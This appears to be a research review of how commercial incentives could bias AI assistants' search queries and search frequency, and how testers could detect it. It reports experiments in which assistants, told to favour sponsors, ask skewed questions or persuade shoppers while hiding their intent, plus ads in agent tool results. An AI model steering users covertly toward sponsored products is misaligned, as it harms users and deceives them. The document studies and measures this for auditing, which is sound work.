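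The same remedy would probably be weaker for searches, because a comparison table can only include options the assistant has found. If the query returned nothing about the free webinar service, a neutral table of paid services would still leave the user with the wrong choice. A user could instead name the missing fact ("check whether the free service can share a screen without a download"), which gives the assistant something specific to search for. Maier and colleagues did not test how their sentences affect queries.

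### The question an assistant asks a shopper

A biased search query is most like a biased question to the user, because in both cases the assistant chooses what to find out before it recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether a sponsor could benefit from this choice even if the model that makes the final recommendation does not know who the sponsor is.

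Each test case had two products. One scored higher on one feature, the other scored higher on a second, and they tied on a third. A simulated user had fixed preferences that the assistant could not see. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the user which of two features mattered more, and the user answered truthfully. The same model then picked a product in a fresh session, where it was given the products, the question and the answer, but no information about the sponsor.

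Li calculated how good each product was for the user as follows:

U = Σ θ · v/10 − (price − lowest price)/400

The sum is over the three features. θ is how much the user cares about a feature, and the three weights add up to 1. v is the product's score on that feature, from 0 to 10. In one example, headphones A cost 103 and score 9, 4 and 6 on the three features, while headphones B cost 114 and score 4, 10 and 6. A user with weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 cares most about the first feature, so A is worth 0.76 to them and B is worth 0.53.

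Suppose B is sponsored. The assistant asks whether comfort (the second feature) matters more than battery life (the third), but doesn't ask about the first feature, which this user cares about most. The user truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender picks B. Nobody has lied, and B is the sensible choice given that answer.

Li compared three instructions for the model that wrote the question. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The soft one was to stay helpful, but it also mentioned that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product. The targeted one was to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's.

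| Instruction | Sponsored product chosen, of 40 cases | Change in average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | – |
| Soft | 40% | 0 |
| Targeted | 70% | −0.055 |

The targeted question made 12 users worse off and none better off. All 12 would have been better served by the rival product. In 16 of the 40 cases, the sponsored product was already the best choice and all three instructions led users to it, so the targeted question did no harm.

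With the soft instruction, GPT-6 Sol still asked about both distinguishing features in 39 of the 40 cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the 40 cases came from only 20 combinations of products and preferences, each tested with each product as the sponsor. Even if the 20 combinations had been fully independent, finding no changes would be compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 14%. They were not fully independent, because they all used the same template.

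Li's soft instruction had no effect, while Wu and colleagues' mild instruction changed recommendations in most models. This could be because Wu and colleagues asked their models to prioritise the sponsor, whereas Li mentioned only that the platform would benefit. Li also tested a newer model, which could explain some or all of the difference. Or choosing a fair question may be easier for a model than choosing a product against its operator's wishes. Separating these explanations would require testing both tasks with the same model and the same instruction.

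An assistant that applied the targeted instruction to search would write a query such as "webinar software with studio-quality recording" for a user who needs screen sharing. Li's results make it plausible that the choice of query could change what a user buys, even with a neutral recommender. They do not show that assistants choose such queries on their own, because the harmful questions followed an explicit instruction. Li suggests testing next whether an assistant leaves products out of the list of candidates. An overly narrow search query can have this effect.

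### Training that rewards revenue

An operator could favour sellers by rewarding the assistant for revenue during training, without writing any instructions. Wu and colleagues mention reward-based training as a way to promote sponsored products but did not test it, so their results don't show how it affects recommendations, let alone queries.

The mathematics shows why even a small reward could matter. For the type of training objective that Jin and colleagues used, the theoretically best model has a known form:

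π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

As before, x is the question, y is an attempt, including its queries and answer, r is the reward, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose two searches both lead to the right answer, one through a seller's page and the other through an encyclopaedia, and the reference model is equally likely to run either. If the reward depends only on the answer, the trained model will keep using each half the time. Now suppose the seller's page earns a bonus of 0.02, a fiftieth of the reward for a correct answer. If β is 0.01, the odds in favour of the seller's page become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model would choose it 88% of the time. Every answer would still be correct, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the change.

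The numbers are invented, and actual training seldom reaches this theoretical optimum. A company could also reward revenue indirectly, for example by training a model to produce answers with product links that people click. Such training would not prove that the company intended to influence the queries.

### Advertisements in tool results

Assistants can also receive advertisements while they work. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. When an assistant searches for products through an MCP server, a program that offers such tools, the model reads the server's reply, including any ads.

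The researchers found 101,363 open servers on the internet and sent test queries to read-only tools. Ads are still rare. Only 579 of the servers (0.57%) showed any evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to a test query. The researchers could not examine servers that require a login, so they treat these numbers as a lower bound. The census covers separate services that people connect to an assistant, not the web search built into ChatGPT or Claude.

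Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label. About 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. Around 65% of the links did not show where they led. Most ads whose source the researchers could identify came from the server's operator, usually as affiliate links.

The study also includes a direct test of query wording. The researchers took 171 tools that returned ads and searched each for two topics, once with the topic alone and once with a different intent. For 137 of the tools, the second query had the form "buy [topic] online". For the other 34, it asked how the thing works. They compared the sets of ads with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

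J = number of ads in both sets / number of ads in either set

Repeating a query exactly gave an average similarity of 0.94. Changing the intent but keeping the topic lowered the similarity by 0.40, about as much as changing the topic did. So if an assistant adds "buy" to a query, it may receive different ads than the user's original words would have.

Pouryousef and colleagues' result concerns how a query's wording affects the ads returned, not how ads affect the wording of later queries. It also shows that the ads differed, but not that the purchase queries returned more of them. The study did not look beyond the server's reply. To show that ads push queries towards sellers, a study would have to insert an ad into one of two otherwise identical replies and compare the assistant's next query in each case.

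Other experiments suggest that a label would change what the assistant does. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, earlier studies found that shopping assistants were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". The effect was weaker when the assistant's instructions said it worked for a booking platform. If an affiliate link has no label, the model could treat the product name as an ordinary search result worth looking up.

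### What the companies promise

Most of the large assistants now have some connection to advertising or shopping. Qiu and Mei summarised what the companies' own pages said in May 2026.

| Assistant | Stated position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans; ads do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation |
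| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; conversations may be used to personalise ads on Meta's apps |
| Perplexity | Product listings and direct purchases; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |

OpenAI's 2026 statement "Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT" links advertising to wider access. People who cannot afford a subscription may be better off with an assistant that shows ads than with none. If ads are labelled and clearly separated from the answer, users can discount them, which they cannot do if a sponsor has influenced the answer itself. Qiu and Mei add that people with little time can benefit from seeing relevant products. Wu and colleagues reply that an assistant with ads is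 probably less useful than the same assistant without them, which reduces the value of wider access.

In "Claude is a space to think", Anthropic announced that Claude would not carry ads. This policy removes one reason for an operator to reward sellers or write sponsors into the model's instructions. It does not affect the commercial pages the model reads or the habits it learned from the web. Claude had no ads when Petrovic asked it about webinars, but it still relied mostly on sellers' blogs and product lists.

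OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers, as Qiu and Mei report it, does not mention search queries, but it should partly cover them. If an advertiser's payment changed a query, and the new results changed the answer, the ad would have influenced the answer. A changed query that left the answer the same would not break the promise. A query that favoured sellers because of the model's training would not break it either, since no ad would be involved. It's less clear how the promise applies to revenue from shopping features such as Instant Checkout, which lets users buy products within ChatGPT.

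According to OpenAI's documentation, an auction selects ads mainly by their relevance to the conversation's context and intent. This is compatible with the promise, because a system can match an ad to a conversation without changing the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues mention an independent audit which confirmed that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer and separate from it, but an audit of the page layout cannot establish how the assistant chose its queries.

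Perplexity has come closer to selling a query. Qiu and Mei list its "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which the company has reportedly phased out, as one of the few deployed examples of behavioural redirection. When a user accepts a suggested question, it becomes their next request, so an advertiser can influence what the assistant looks up. Users can at least read the suggested question and ignore it, but they normally can't read or reject a query that the assistant writes for itself.

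OpenAI shows ads on some plans and not others, so a tester could partly test its promise. The tester could send the same messages from accounts on both kinds of plan, many times and with memory off, and compare the queries wherever the search trace includes them. If the queries favoured sellers only on the plans with ads, OpenAI would need to explain why. The tester would first have to make sure both accounts used the same model, because a cheaper plan may come with a different one.

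## Searching more often than the answer needs

Operators can influence how often an assistant searches as well as what it searches for. An extra search takes time, usually costs money, and gives the model more text that could mislead it, but it may also prevent a wrong answer. To call a search excessive, a tester has to know what the assistant would have answered without it.

### When a search is worth making

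Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, break the decision into need, utility and affordability. A model needs a search if it would answer badly without one. The utility of the search is the change it makes to the quality of the answer:

Δ = score with search − score without search

Affordability concerns whether the gain justifies the cost. A search is worthwhile when

E[Δ] > c

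Here E[Δ] is the average gain the assistant can expect from a search before running it, and c is the time and money the search takes, expressed on the same scale as the score. Δ already includes most of the effect of distraction, because irrelevant pages that make an answer worse also lower its score. If the model can already answer perfectly, Δ cannot be positive.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) provides figures for estimating the gain. In tests from August 2026, four models answered 783 factual questions both with search off and with it on. All the facts predated the models' knowledge cutoffs, so in principle the models didn't need to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 of the questions.

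| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

(The counts for the other three models conflict with the accuracy figures in the same paper.)

In 243 cases, or 36%, Haiku would have been right without searching, and in 33 of them the answer with search was wrong. Yet searching produced 262 more correct answers overall. The expected gain from one search is

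gain = p · f − (1 − p) · h

where p is the chance that the model would be wrong without searching, f is the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and h is the chance that it spoils a right one. For Haiku, f was about 67% and h about 14%. At those rates, a free search would improve accuracy on average whenever the model had more than a 17% chance of being wrong. In practice, f and h probably vary a lot between questions.

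In the webinar example, the assistant needs to find out whether the free service can share a screen, so the first search should improve the answer a lot. Once it has found a current help page that answers the question, another search would add little.

### Why a search rate proves little

Wu, Lee and colleagues gave seven models 500 requests to describe things that people had mentioned in real chats. They scored the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1 when the model never searched, always searched, or decided for itself whether to search. They also calculated the score each model would have got if, for every request, it had chosen whichever of searching or not searching gave the more accurate answer. The percentages show how often the model searched.

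| Model | Never | Always | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B searched at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS-120B benefited a lot from searching and should have done it about twice as often. GPT-5.5 searched slightly less often than ideal but gained nothing on average, apparently because it searched on the wrong requests. Only Gemma clearly searched too often, yet it still scored much higher than it did without search.

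The last column overstates what any model could achieve. It takes the better of two scores for each request, so chance differences between the two runs count as gains. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which the researchers had to run with some randomness.

A model that rarely uses a tool can still give worse answers when the tool is available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first without any tool and then with a related tool that the question did not require. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it used the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast used the tool twice as often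 as Gemini and answered every question correctly.

The tools were calculators, translators and narrow lookup services, and a general web search may not have the same effect. Still, the result shows why a test of searching needs a condition with the search tool removed, since the tool's presence could change the answer even when the assistant doesn't use it.

### The same 1,000 messages with search on and off

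Amani and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the 1,000 opening messages described earlier. Half of those messages had originally triggered a search, a much higher share than in ordinary conversations, so the models' search rates in the experiment do not reflect everyday use.

The researchers first let each model decide whether to search. When a model searched, they had it answer the same message again with search disabled. Another language model scored both sets of answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. Each cell gives the score with search, then without.

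| Model | Messages searched | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

Searching clearly improved GPT-5.3-chat's answers on all three measures. With search, Claude's answers became slightly more complete but slightly less factual and less relevant, which is evidence that Claude searches more often than it needs to. Claude's high search rate alone isn't evidence of this, because Grok searched almost as often and its factuality rose by half a point.

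Claude's averages also do not show that most of its searches were useless. Claude searched for nearly everything, so small losses on many messages could have offset large gains on others. If GPT-5.3-chat searched only when the need was greatest, its average gain would be large for that reason. A fairer comparison would use only the roughly 130 messages for which all four models searched.

All four models scored higher on messages they answered without searching. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.97 for factuality on these messages. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they do not need to search. But these messages may have been easier, and the experiment did not make the models search for them, so it cannot show how much a search would have helped.

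The scores are uncertain. Three people rated 30 answers, and the model acting as judge came within one point of their median in 67% of cases for factuality, 73% for completeness and 77% for relevance. With so few answers, the true figure for factuality could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Averaging over 825 messages largely cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. A judge with outdated knowledge might mark down correct recent facts, which would make searching look worse than it was. A systematic error could account for Claude's losses of 0.12 and 0.13 points, but it would have to be much larger to account for GPT-5.3-chat's gains of about 0.7 to 1.0.

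### Exchanging the harness instructions

Amani and colleagues put the search instructions of three OpenAI models into a common format and swapped them among the models to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. The table shows how many of the 1,000 messages led each model (columns) to search under each set of instructions (rows).

| Instructions written for | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by o4-mini |
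|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 407 | 478 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 145 | 417 | 640 |
| o4-mini | 169 | 440 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini made 478 searches instead of 634, a drop of a quarter. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made with the same instructions. So the model mattered more than the instructions in this experiment. The researchers added the instructions as a developer message and could not remove any built-in ones, so a full replacement might have had a larger effect.

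GPT-5.3-chat's instructions list more reasons to search than the other two sets do, and give more detailed guidance on when to search. An auditor who counted the reasons would have expected these instructions to increase searching.

The exchange does not show whether o4-mini dropped the searches it did not need. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it did. Its benchmark has 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with calculations ranging from small to enormous and facts from well-known to invented. Without special instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike. For one small model, each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy about 2.5 times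 as much as each call avoided on an easy task.

A model's internal state seems to indicate whether it needs a tool more accurately than its behaviour does. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that state just before the model starts to reply. Given one task that needs a tool and one that does not, the classifier ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. When the researchers used the classifier to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

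Better decisions about when to search can mean more searching. Wu, Lee and colleagues built a similar classifier, which made GPT-OSS-120B search for 72% of their 500 requests instead of 30%, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.76.

### Questions that no search can answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measure excess by what each correct response costs:

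cost per correct response = Σ ( g + 0.25 · i + 500 · n ) / number of correct responses

The sum covers all questions. For each question, g is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model writes, i is the number it reads, including search results, and n is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. The figure rises if extra searches add cost without adding correct responses.

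Half of the 1,188 questions have no definite answer, and a model's response to these counts as correct if it declines to answer. On average across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct responses on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search also doubled the cost per correct response.

When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times per question, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. Its performance on unanswerable questions kept getting worse, and the cost kept rising.

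Models did worst on questions that lacked necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. Searching can't reveal which one the user means. Similarly, an assistant asked "what should I use for a webinar?" can't learn the user's budget from product lists, but it could find out by asking the user one short question.

Poor search results also raised the cost, which was 3.6 times as high with a noisy collection of web pages as with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues attribute this to additional searching, though longer pages could also contribute because the formula counts the text the model reads. If Xie and colleagues are right, a badly worded query that returns poor results could lead to more searches.

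Models responded correctly to unanswerable questions more often, by 11.5 percentage points on average, when they were told they could decline, shown examples, or asked to judge first whether the question was answerable. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 1.6 points.

### Failing to search

An assistant can also answer from memory when it should have searched, an error that *Search Wisely* (2025) calls under-search. Kale tested for it with 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched on 87.5% (GPT-5-mini) to 93.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

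Most of the errors, however, came after a search. Even GPT-5, the best of the four models, got only 71.4% of these questions right. Kale had two people classify a sample of the failed searches. On the 783 questions about older facts, 50% to 60% of the failures came from the query, which left out an important name or condition or drifted from the question. On the questions about recent changes, poor sources caused about as many failures as poor queries. This is some of the most direct evidence that an assistant's wording leads to wrong answers, although it is not about commercial wording.

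Answers were also less accurate when a model searched twice. On the recent questions, GPT-5-mini was right 84% of the time after one search and 68% after two. Kale treats such declines as a sign that repeated searching seldom makes up for a failed first attempt. But the second search may not have caused the lower accuracy, since models probably search again when a question is hard.

Reducing unnecessary searches can increase the number of necessary searches a model misses. *HiPRAG* (2025) reports results for a small model trained in two ways. When training discouraged only unnecessary searches, the over-search rate was 4.9% and the under-search rate was 52.7%. When training discouraged only missing searches, the rates were 6.6% and 16.9%. An operator who compared only unnecessary searches would have preferred the first version, although it was far more likely to skip a search it needed.

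Estimates of under-search depend on how missing searches are identified. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a separate language model to judge whether the assistant answered too early, based on the question, the search history and the answer. This measure excludes cases in which the assistant had enough evidence but reasoned badly. By this measure, the paper's training method reduced under-search from 35.6% to 30.1%. Rates were higher when based on the assistant's own estimates of what it knew, which the method uses during training.

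### What an operator gains or loses

Unnecessary searching can arise without any commercial motive. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to training that rewards only a correct final answer, as in the method of Jin and colleagues described earlier. Such training does not penalize a pointless search as long as the answer is right. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, models used tools more and more as training went on. Also rewarding efficiency cut tool calls by 67% for a medium-sized model and 61% for a larger one without reducing accuracy. The paper did not test web search.

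The financial effect of an extra search depends on who pays for it. According to Kale, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge programmers $10 per 1,000 searches. Extra searches therefore bring in revenue, and the company may also bill for the text that the results add. Any profit depends on what a search costs the company. In an app that is free or has a fixed monthly price, the operator pays for every search, and the user waits longer for the answer. Advertising or sales commissions could offset the operator's cost if the extra searches led to purchases. More accurate and up-to-date answers could also attract users, which would give an operator an honest reason to search more.

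None of these studies tested whether commercial incentives affect how often an operator's assistant searches. The gap in search rates between GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also does not fit a simple commercial explanation. OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT and its model searched least, while Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and its model searched most. This is weak evidence because Amani and colleagues used the programming interfaces, not the apps. But both companies charge the same price per search through those interfaces, so price alone cannot explain the gap.

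A high search rate for shopping requests, like the one Tannenbaum found for ChatGPT, also has an innocent explanation, since prices and products change often. If a company offers the same model both with a charge per search and at a fixed price, a tester could get stronger evidence by sending identical messages to both versions and comparing how often they search and how good their answers are. If the version with the charge searched more without giving better answers, the company's income would be a plausible cause, provided that both versions had the same harness instructions apart from those on when to search.

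## Why biased wording is harder to detect than excessive searching

If an operator made its assistant search twice as often, waiting times and search costs would rise, and people who never read a query could notice. Waiting times and costs would stay the same if the number of searches didn't change but the assistant's usual query for the webinar user went from "larkcast share screen without download" to "best webinar software 2026". (Larkcast is the invented free service.) Someone would have to read the queries, know what the users needed and compare many cases to find that change.

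Biased wording is therefore usually harder to detect, but not always. Much depends on who is looking and on what the search trace contains.

### Signs in the search trace

A programmer who uses Claude can notice an extra search in several ways. According to Anthropic, each response includes the number of searches, and if a program displays the answer as Claude writes it, the text pauses while a search runs. Anthropic charges for each successful search. It also charges for the text of the results, both in that turn and in later turns of the conversation.

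Programmers can also compare the number of searches with published guidance. Anthropic says in its documentation that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while research comparing several things can take 10 or more. It also lists requests for which Claude searches, such as current prices, and requests it answers directly, such as established facts. The documentation has no similar guidance on how often a query should contain "best" or a brand name. Such guidance would be hard to write because the right wording depends on what the user needs.

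The two webinar queries would look identical in all these figures, since each is one search and costs one cent. Each also looks reasonable alone. The bias would be a pattern of sending general product queries more often than users' needs justify, which someone reading a single trace cannot see. The trace also doesn't include the better query that the assistant could have sent.

Relying on search counts can even lead an operator to the wrong remedy. If the first query returns only lists of paid products, a good assistant will search again for the missing fact. An operator who looked only at the count might cap searches at one, which would prevent the second, helpful search.

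### Who can see the queries

| Observer | Signs of excessive searching | Signs of biased wording |
|---|---|---|
| User | A longer wait | Usually only the answer and its citations |
| Developer using the programming interface | Number of searches, delay and cost | The text of most queries |
| Researcher with donated data | Number of searches on all four platforms | Queries from some platforms and some turns |
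| Company | All of the above, for every user | Every query, with the conversation and instructions behind it |

What users can see depends partly on the rules for developers. Google says programmers who connect Gemini to Google Search must enable a feature called Search Suggestions. An older version of its documentation describes these as suggested queries that apps have to display. Google supplies web code for displaying them and gives the developer a list of the queries the model used. An unofficial copy of the documentation, *Use Google Search suggestions*, tells developers to display the queries that come with the response without changing them.

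OpenAI and Anthropic require developers to show citations, but their web-search documentation does not require them to show search queries. These requirements apply to apps that other companies build, so they do not establish what the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps show.

Developers can read most queries. OpenAI's search records usually include them, and OpenAI can also return every web address the model consulted, which is often more than the model cites. Anthropic returns the query and the address, title and age of each result, but encrypts the page text. A developer can see that Claude received a shop's page but has to open the page to read it, and the shop may have changed it since.

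Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool also let Claude filter the results with code before reading them. In the latest version, developers who don't need the raw search content can leave these searches out of the response, including their queries and results. Anthropic notes that this does not affect token usage, so developers can still see the cost of a search when they can't see its wording.

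Donated data shows researchers the conversation around a search, so they can judge what the user needed. But the exports omit DeepSeek's queries and, by the earlier estimate, those for nearly two-thirds of the ChatGPT turns that included a search. For some assistants, the donated data also contains few searches. The 102 Claude users in Amani and colleagues' study contributed 64,354 turns, of which only 1,696 included a search. A study of shopping queries could use only a fraction of those.

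The company has the best access to the data, but the figures it routinely watches may be misleading. *TourMart*, the simulated audit of travel assistants, points out that bookings rise if the assistant finds travellers a better match, but also if it talks them into a worse one that earns more commission. A test of whether a change increases bookings therefore cannot be used to distinguish good advice from steering. Similarly, a shift in queries towards sellers could appear on a company's dashboard as higher sales, while unnecessary searches in an app with a fixed monthly price would appear as higher costs. The company has an obvious financial reason to investigate higher costs, but less reason to question higher sales.

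### How many runs a test needs

Even with full access to the queries, a tester needs more data to detect a change in wording than an equally large change in the search rate. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the approximate number of observations needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

p and q are the two proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so the test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. Squaring their sum gives the factor of 7.84. All the proportions in this example are invented.

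Suppose a change in the harness instructions raises the share of prompts that lead to a search from 30% to 40%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 prompts with each set of instructions. Software can count the searches almost without error.

Now suppose the search rate stays at 30%, but the share of searches with a commercial query rises from 50% to 60%. That is also a rise of 10 percentage points, but someone has to label the queries, and labellers make mistakes. Assume they recognise 85% of the commercial queries (the sensitivity) and 85% of the others (the specificity). The share they report is then

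observed share = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

where p is the true share. A true 50% still appears as 50%, but a true 60% appears as 57%. The tester has to detect a difference of 7 points instead of 10, which takes about 792 searches per group. If only 30% of prompts lead to a search, the tester needs about 2,640 prompts per group.

| What the tester wants to detect | Needed in each group |
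|---|---|
| Search rate rises from 30% to 40% | 353 prompts |
| Commercial share rises from 50% to 60%, perfect labels | 384 searches |
| The same rise, labels 85% accurate | 792 searches |
| The same rise and labels, 30% of prompts lead to a search | 2,640 prompts |

Each search counts once here, even if it contains several queries. Those queries come from the same message and resemble each other, so counting them separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

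Testing for biased wording takes about 7.5 times as many prompts as testing for excessive searching. Labelling errors roughly double the number, and prompts that lead to no search multiply it by another 3.3. A tester can avoid most of the second increase by choosing prompts that nearly always trigger a search.

An accuracy of 85% is a reasonable assumption. Amani and colleagues' human labellers agreed 78% of the time. If there were only two possible labels, people who were each right about 87% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree that often. The comparison is rough because the actual scheme had four types. If three people with 85% accuracy label each search and the majority decides, the accuracy rises to 94% and the tester needs about 500 searches per group instead of 792. The gain is smaller if the same ambiguous queries confuse everyone.

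Two groups of 792 searches would cost about $16 at Anthropic's price, plus the charge for the text. Most of the expense would be paying people to label the queries and check the retrieved pages for the deciding facts.

A larger sample does not correct labelling errors that differ between the groups. Suppose 50% of queries are commercial in both groups, and labellers recognise 85% of the commercial queries in each. If they recognise 75% of the non-commercial queries in one group and 85% in the other, the first group will appear to have 55% commercial queries and the second 50%. This is another reason to hide from labellers which group each query came from.

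### Sending the same messages twice

A tester can reduce the numbers by sending the same messages under both conditions and comparing the results in pairs. The differences between one message and another then matter much less. The approximate number of pairs is

n = 7.84 · (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of pairs in which the two results differ, and δ is the net difference between the conditions. In the best case for the search rate, 10% of messages lead to a search only with the new instructions and none only with the old ones. Both d and δ are then 10%, and the tester needs about 71 pairs instead of two groups of 353.

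Pairing helps less with wording because of labelling errors. Even when a query's true type is the same in both runs, labellers with 85% accuracy will give the two runs different labels about 25% of the time. If the only real change is that 10% of searches become commercial, d rises to about 30% and δ falls to 7%, so the tester needs about 479 pairs. With perfect labels, 71 pairs would be enough for wording too, so paired tests especially benefit from accurate labels.

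Random variation between runs raises d for both kinds of test. The assistant also has to search in both runs for the tester to compare the wording. If the same 30% of messages lead to a search in both runs, the tester needs about 1,600 messages to get 479 pairs.

*TourMart* shows that a paired test can need only a few changed decisions to detect an effect. In a supplementary run with its second simulated traveller, the sales message changed the decision in only eight of 270 pairs, each time from refusal to acceptance. A result at least this one-sided would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the main sample of 143 pairs had not given a significant result.

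### When queries are easier to judge than counts

The sample-size example makes excessive searching look easier to detect than it is. With 353 prompts per group, a tester can detect that the search rate rose, but not whether the extra searches were unnecessary. The search rate also doesn't always reflect the model's judgement. OpenAI's older programming interface always runs a web search before the model responds, so developers testing through it would find a rate of 100%.

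To show that searches were unnecessary, the tester has to compare answers with and without search, which can also take hundreds of messages. Amani and colleagues compared 825 pairs of answers and found a drop of 0.12 points in Claude's factuality score, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

People may also find it harder to agree on the quality of an answer than on the type of a query. In Amani and colleagues' checks, agreement between human labellers was 0.57 for query types but only 0.005 for the factuality of answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures use different formulas, and the second can be low simply because one person consistently gives higher scores than another. The labellers' factuality scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but a difference of 0.12 points is small compared with disagreements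 of up to a whole point.

A logged query, by contrast, can be obviously wrong. If a user writes "I already have Larkcast and only want to know whether it can share a screen", and the assistant searches for "best webinar software 2026", a developer can see the mismatch from one trace. Counting the searches would not reveal it. When the traces are available to read and the mismatch is this plain, biased wording is easier to find than excessive searching.

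Software can also find branded queries with few labelling errors, although it cannot identify which are harmful. Detecting a rise in branded queries from 5% to 10% of searches would take about 431 searches per group.

Reading an assistant's search queries works best for finding large, obvious mismatches with what the user asked. When the bias is mild, most individual queries are defensible, and the evidence is again a pattern across many users. Whoever reviews the queries also needs to see the conversation to know what the user asked.

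### How often shoppers notice steering

Whether users notice biased queries is untested, but one experiment measured whether shoppers notice a biased assistant. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

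Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed to favour certain books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

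| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

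The persuasive assistant nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page. Random choice would have produced a share of 20%. When the assistant hid its intention, it still had a considerable effect, and the detection score fell below 10%. Only 14.6% of that group noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias in the first place. The search page's even lower detection score is less alarming, because putting sponsored books first had hardly any effect there.

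The experiment tested persuasion in conversation, not search queries. The assistants did write queries to search the catalogue, but each query returned five books and the software randomly designated one as sponsored, so a fifth of the results were sponsored regardless of the wording.

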